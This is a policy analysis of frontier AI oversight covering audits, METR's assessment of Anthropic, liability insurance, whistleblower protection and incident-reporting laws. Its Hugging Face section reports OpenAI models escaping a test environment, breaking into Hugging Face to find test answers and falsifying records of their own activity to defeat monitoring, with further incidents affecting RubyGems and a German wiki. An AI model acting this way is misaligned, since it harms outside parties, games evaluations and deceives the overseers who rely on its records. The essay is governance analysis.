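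METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests frontier models, published an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. METR had API access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR got much more than a customer gets, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text, though METR approved the final version.

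Standards have developed more slowly. Brundage and colleagues describe them as nascent and say most evaluators work under confidential contracts written case by case. They recommend an accreditation scheme and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Connecticut has a small new pilot scheme that lets a state department approve up to five private organisations to certify AI companies, according to Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

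In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to use licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. The government would license the auditors instead of the developers.

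An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, better than it suits AI models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would add automatic monitoring and a review after each major release or serious incident, and would treat a finding as out of date once its assumptions no longer held.

### How much assurance an audit can give

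Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence people can place in an audit:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
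- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A regulator who wanted to license a developer today therefore could not get an audit that ruled out serious deception. This is a good reason to take Jones's warning about overconfidence seriously.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues checked the 300 most recent cases in a public database of AI incidents and found that these four categories covered every case involving both frontier AI and very significant harm. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 do not cover the social harms, so an audit that only checked compliance with those laws could miss such harms.

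### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 went much deeper than its usual tests. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Gathering this evidence would not require the company to hand over a copy of its weights.

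METR used Anthropic's own capability index as its main measure of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025, scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

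METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic also increased the compute available to its researchers.

Readers can't check much of this, because the published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

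Anthropic's reason is plausible, since better algorithms are a large part of a developer's lead. But some of the redacted evidence bears on an important conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Without the redacted details, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted one to the public. This would protect the algorithms and still let a government check the evidence.

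Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish a similar figure.

Even so, METR's access revealed information that Anthropic's own report, published in August, had not. The published report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly under double and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the confidential version.

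The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as before, where AI is a plausible cause. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment.

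On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have influenced this, but Anthropic had told investors earlier that month that it might meet the threshold very soon.

METR has also been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used its models. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A legal duty to admit auditors would reduce this problem, provided the company couldn't choose a more lenient auditor.

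### Should insurers do the checking?

Under most proposals, AI developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Gabriel Weil, who has written on liability, thinks this would encourage lenient audits, because auditors want repeat business and developers can switch to another auditor. He compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies.

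A government could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors. Weil replies that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements, and that governments use private auditors because they lack that expertise. This seems a little too strong, since checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing them all. Brundage and colleagues, who include Weil, propose other safeguards, such as a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

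Another option is to hold auditors strictly liable for problems they miss. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that this approach, which others have proposed for financial markets, would not transfer well to AI.

Weil's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or pay a specialist to do it, and set a premium. An insurer that set the premium too low would lose money on claims, and one that set it too high would lose the developer to a competitor. The insurer would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to insist on fixes. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models were safe.

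This works only if courts can hold developers responsible for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a non-resident fellow, had earlier published a more sceptical argument that insurers probably cannot model many of the most significant AI risks accurately or get their customers to take meaningful precautions. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear.

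Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. *The coverage gap* describes new standard wording that lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

One reason is that many businesses rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay more than $50 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. If all 100 use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.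 An insurer that covers only a few frontier developers can't spread the risk across many customers.

In response, Weil proposes making insurance compulsory, which would create demand for it. Insurers still wouldn't have to offer it, though Weil would accept a developer having to slow down or change direction because it couldn't afford the premium.

Extreme catastrophes are harder to price into insurance. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If its insurance pays at most $5 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $5 million a year, so the premium would reflect about 0.5% of the risk. Weil accepts that premiums will not capture such risks. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe and letting courts award punitive damages after near-misses.

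Jones also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security against model theft, make catastrophes less likely too. An insurer would have a financial reason to insist on those precautions, but much less reason to pay for tests that look only for catastrophic capabilities. A government would still need to require those tests.

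## Incident reporting and whistleblowing

An audit shows outsiders how a company was working at one time. If something goes wrong after the auditors leave, a government depends on somebody noticing and reporting it. Jones covers such reporting in three parts of the catalogue, which differ mainly in who makes the report and who receives it.

### Who reports to whom

Incident monitoring is about learning from failures, near-misses and unexpected behaviour. Jones gives five steps:

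1. Identify possible incidents.
2. Investigate what happened.
3. Analyse the facts to find the factors that contributed.
4. Work out lessons that could prevent a repeat.
5. Share the findings, recommend changes and follow them up.

Jones doesn't specify who should investigate failures. A company could investigate its own, or a government could set up an independent body like those that investigate air accidents.

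Responsible disclosure programmes let the public, including users and outside researchers, report problems. Reports normally go to the company, through something as simple as an email address or web form. The company might pay a reward, known as a bug bounty, which often rises with the severity of the problem. It would usually publish the details after fixing the problem, so that others could learn from them.

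These ideas come from cybersecurity, where it is standard practice to list flaws in a public register maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. Jones also borrows from Resolver, a UK service that helps consumers take complaints to companies. A similar body for AI could help users write better reports, forward them to the developer and keep a record that would show which companies never acted on them.

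Whistleblowers are people close to an AI company, such as employees, contractors and auditors. They may know about problems that users can't see, but the company can punish them for speaking up. Jones therefore wants legal protection for them and an outside body to receive their reports. He lists possible protections, including anonymity, a ban on contracts that stop people from going to a regulator, and payments like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower awards.

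### Learning from incidents and having to report them

Jones says much more about learning from incidents than about making companies report them. The catalogue has no entry for a rule requiring developers to report serious failures to an authority within a set number of days. The closest is the entry on writing legislation, where he uses responsible disclosure as an example. To make disclosure compulsory, legislators would have to define the terms, set requirements and penalties, and give a regulator powers to investigate.

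Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cover these choices more fully. They identify seven things that the designers of a reporting system have to decide:

- what the system is for
- who submits reports and who receives them
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must already have happened
- how to enforce the duty
- whether people can report anonymously
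- what happens after a report.

Jones's five steps are mostly about the last of these. The question about harm matters most for the laws that governments have passed since.

In his entry on the design of regulators, Jones warns that regulators may fail to use their powers. His example is the UK's data protection regulator, which had issued only 43 penalties since 2018, although companies had reported 50,000 data breaches to it as likely to put individuals at risk. A low number of fines isn't necessarily bad, however, because companies would be less willing to report breaches if a fine usually followed. The number is more worrying if the regulator also failed to investigate.

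### What Jones found in 2024, and what has changed

In 2024 most AI companies had not set up even basic reporting channels, although many had signed voluntary commitments to do so the year before. Several listed no email address or web form for reports, and according to Jones, most did not appear to review reports.

California's SB 53 now requires part of this. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for people to contact it, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public. This resembles the central body Jones suggested, but covers only very serious incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. A user with a more ordinary problem still depends on the company, which doesn't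 have to reply.

Companies still differed in how much they disclosed about incident reporting. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes formal incident response plans at OpenAI but lists no information on any Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

Jones also found that whistleblower laws did not clearly cover serious AI risks. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 mainly protects people who report a breach of an existing legal obligation, and the UK had not passed an AI law. There was also no obvious body to report to, though Jones thought the competition regulator might be the closest fit. The AI Safety Institute had no public contact details for such reports and no powers to investigate them.

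Jones's best-known example was Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher in the US who refused to sign an exit agreement, though he thought this would cost his family 85% of its wealth, about $1.7 million. Jones wrote that the agreement would have permanently barred Kokotajlo from reporting concerns to a regulator. OpenAI later changed its exit contracts, but Jones pointed out that companies could still use similar agreements.

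In California, SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. It also bars them from retaliating against employees who do. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to, say, their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month.

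SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report breaches of SB 53, but that may not help an engineer who sees a danger that involves no breach. The special protections do not mention contractors, auditors or former employees, so someone in Kokotajlo's position might have to argue about whether the law applied when the company asked them to sign. SB 53 also offers no financial awards, and as a Californian law it is of little use to someone who works for a British developer.

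### The reporting duties now in law

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely follows SB 53. The New York State Senate publishes the full text in *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the current reporting deadlines in *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The EU's incident-reporting duty is in Article 55 of its AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
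|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
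| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes there was an incident | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in Article 55 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
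| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for employees who work on these risks | None in the Act | The EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 applies to breaches of the Act |

California and New York use the same $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but neither Act sets a fine for them if they don't.

In both states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

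New York's deadline is shorter and harder to postpone. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't put off reporting until its investigation is finished.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models left the isolated test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI (2026), they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release.

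Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI publicly came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The first publicly known report to the authorities therefore came from the victim.

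OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and notified the owners of other services its models had used. It also told the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It was less clear whether OpenAI told the US government. When The National (2026) asked, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's cyber office replied before publication.

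Much of what Jones describes under incident monitoring did happen in this case. OpenAI published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed to assess the models' behaviour. Two public collections also recorded the case, the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1604* and the OECD's as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI arranged the technical work itself, and another company might not have.

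### Did US law require a report?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not passed a law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report it or who should investigate. In August, the White House had shown companies a final draft of its AI framework, which had no process for public incident reporting either. New York's Act was not yet in force.

SB 53 was in force, but it probably didn't clearly require a report. Its categories for theft of weights and loss of control apply only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been. There is also no public sign of damage near the law's $1 billion threshold.

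That leaves deception as a possible ground for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions that some of the agents falsified the records of their own activity, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to produce it, but this was a test of hacking. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" before it had to report. In separate recommendations to California, the Institute for Law & AI argues that a developer can't make this judgement with confidence. A company that would rather not report can easily decide that the risk hasn't increased enough.

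SB 53's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another problem. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI used more than that to train the prototype. The Institute for Law & AI expects more efficient algorithms to produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents that involve only models below the threshold, but doesn't require them to, however serious the incident.

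Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but with the incidents combined and names removed.

### Why the EU duty is uncertain

The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the EU AI Act clearly required OpenAI's report to the AI Office, so the report may not show that European law worked better.

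One problem is the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but they did not adapt the definition. Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining possibility is serious harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects, and the models damaged none. California and New York avoid this problem by defining property as tangible or intangible.

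The other reason is that the Act applies mainly to models that a provider has placed on the EU market. OpenAI's prototype, which did most of the hacking, had never been on sale. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, gives the narrow reading, in which the Act exempts pre-market testing and the reporting duty concerns market access.

There is also a good case for a broader reading. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Both include cases where a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. GPT-5.6 Sol also became publicly available on 9 July, before the models compromised Hugging Face's systems. Even an indirect contribution from a model brings an incident under the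 Act, and a useful report would then have to include the prototype.

The Institute for Law & AI prefers this reading because the duty is meant to alert regulators to dangers they would otherwise miss. That seems right as a matter of purpose, since a regulator that heard only about deaths and physical damage would learn about most dangerous behaviour too late. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts, and a company facing a large fine could reasonably argue that the Commission had interpreted the definition too broadly.

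OpenAI's other incidents show why this matters. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and OpenAI did not report it. The company hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It did file a report after its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, although The Next Web judged in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the case fitted neither of the Code's main categories well.

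In the wiki case, outside researchers also found the incident before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A clearer definition wouldn't fix that weakness, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A reporting duty therefore also depends on internal monitoring and on the channels for outsiders that Jones wanted.

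### Investigations and proposed changes

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

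OpenAI replied that it had published its findings, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for disclosing such behaviour. It also objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. A court has not yet decided the case. If the complaint is accurate, the state was still trying to learn about most of these incidents through subpoenas more than eight months after SB 53 came into force.

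Other regulators are also interested. According to Duball, reports emerged the day before Bonta announced the subpoena that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was likely to step up its own probe of OpenAI and other developers. The Next Web inferred from the European Commission's emphasis on precision about remedial measures that officials there were reading OpenAI's report on the wiki case closely.

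California may also change its law. Executive order N-9-26 requires state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover cases like this one. The Institute for Law & AI suggests making certain events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, reportable whether or not they cause harm. These events are easier to recognise than an increase in catastrophic risk. The institute also suggests extending the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones, and to near-misses, which Jones included in incident monitoring.

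A wider definition would produce more reports, but SB 53 gives the state little power to act on them. A developer only has to supply the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Act doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Of Jones's five steps, the law covers the first and leaves most of the other four to the company. The institute wants the office to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

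New York's new office can already consider requiring more information after an incident, without another law. For Europe, the institute suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions as aviation regulators do. This could lead companies to report more near-misses, but a regulator would need an exception for recklessness. Otherwise, a reckless company could escape punishment by reporting first.

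SB 53 also limits how California can share reports. The state can pass them to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it can't send a confidential warning to another developer whose test environment has the same weakness.
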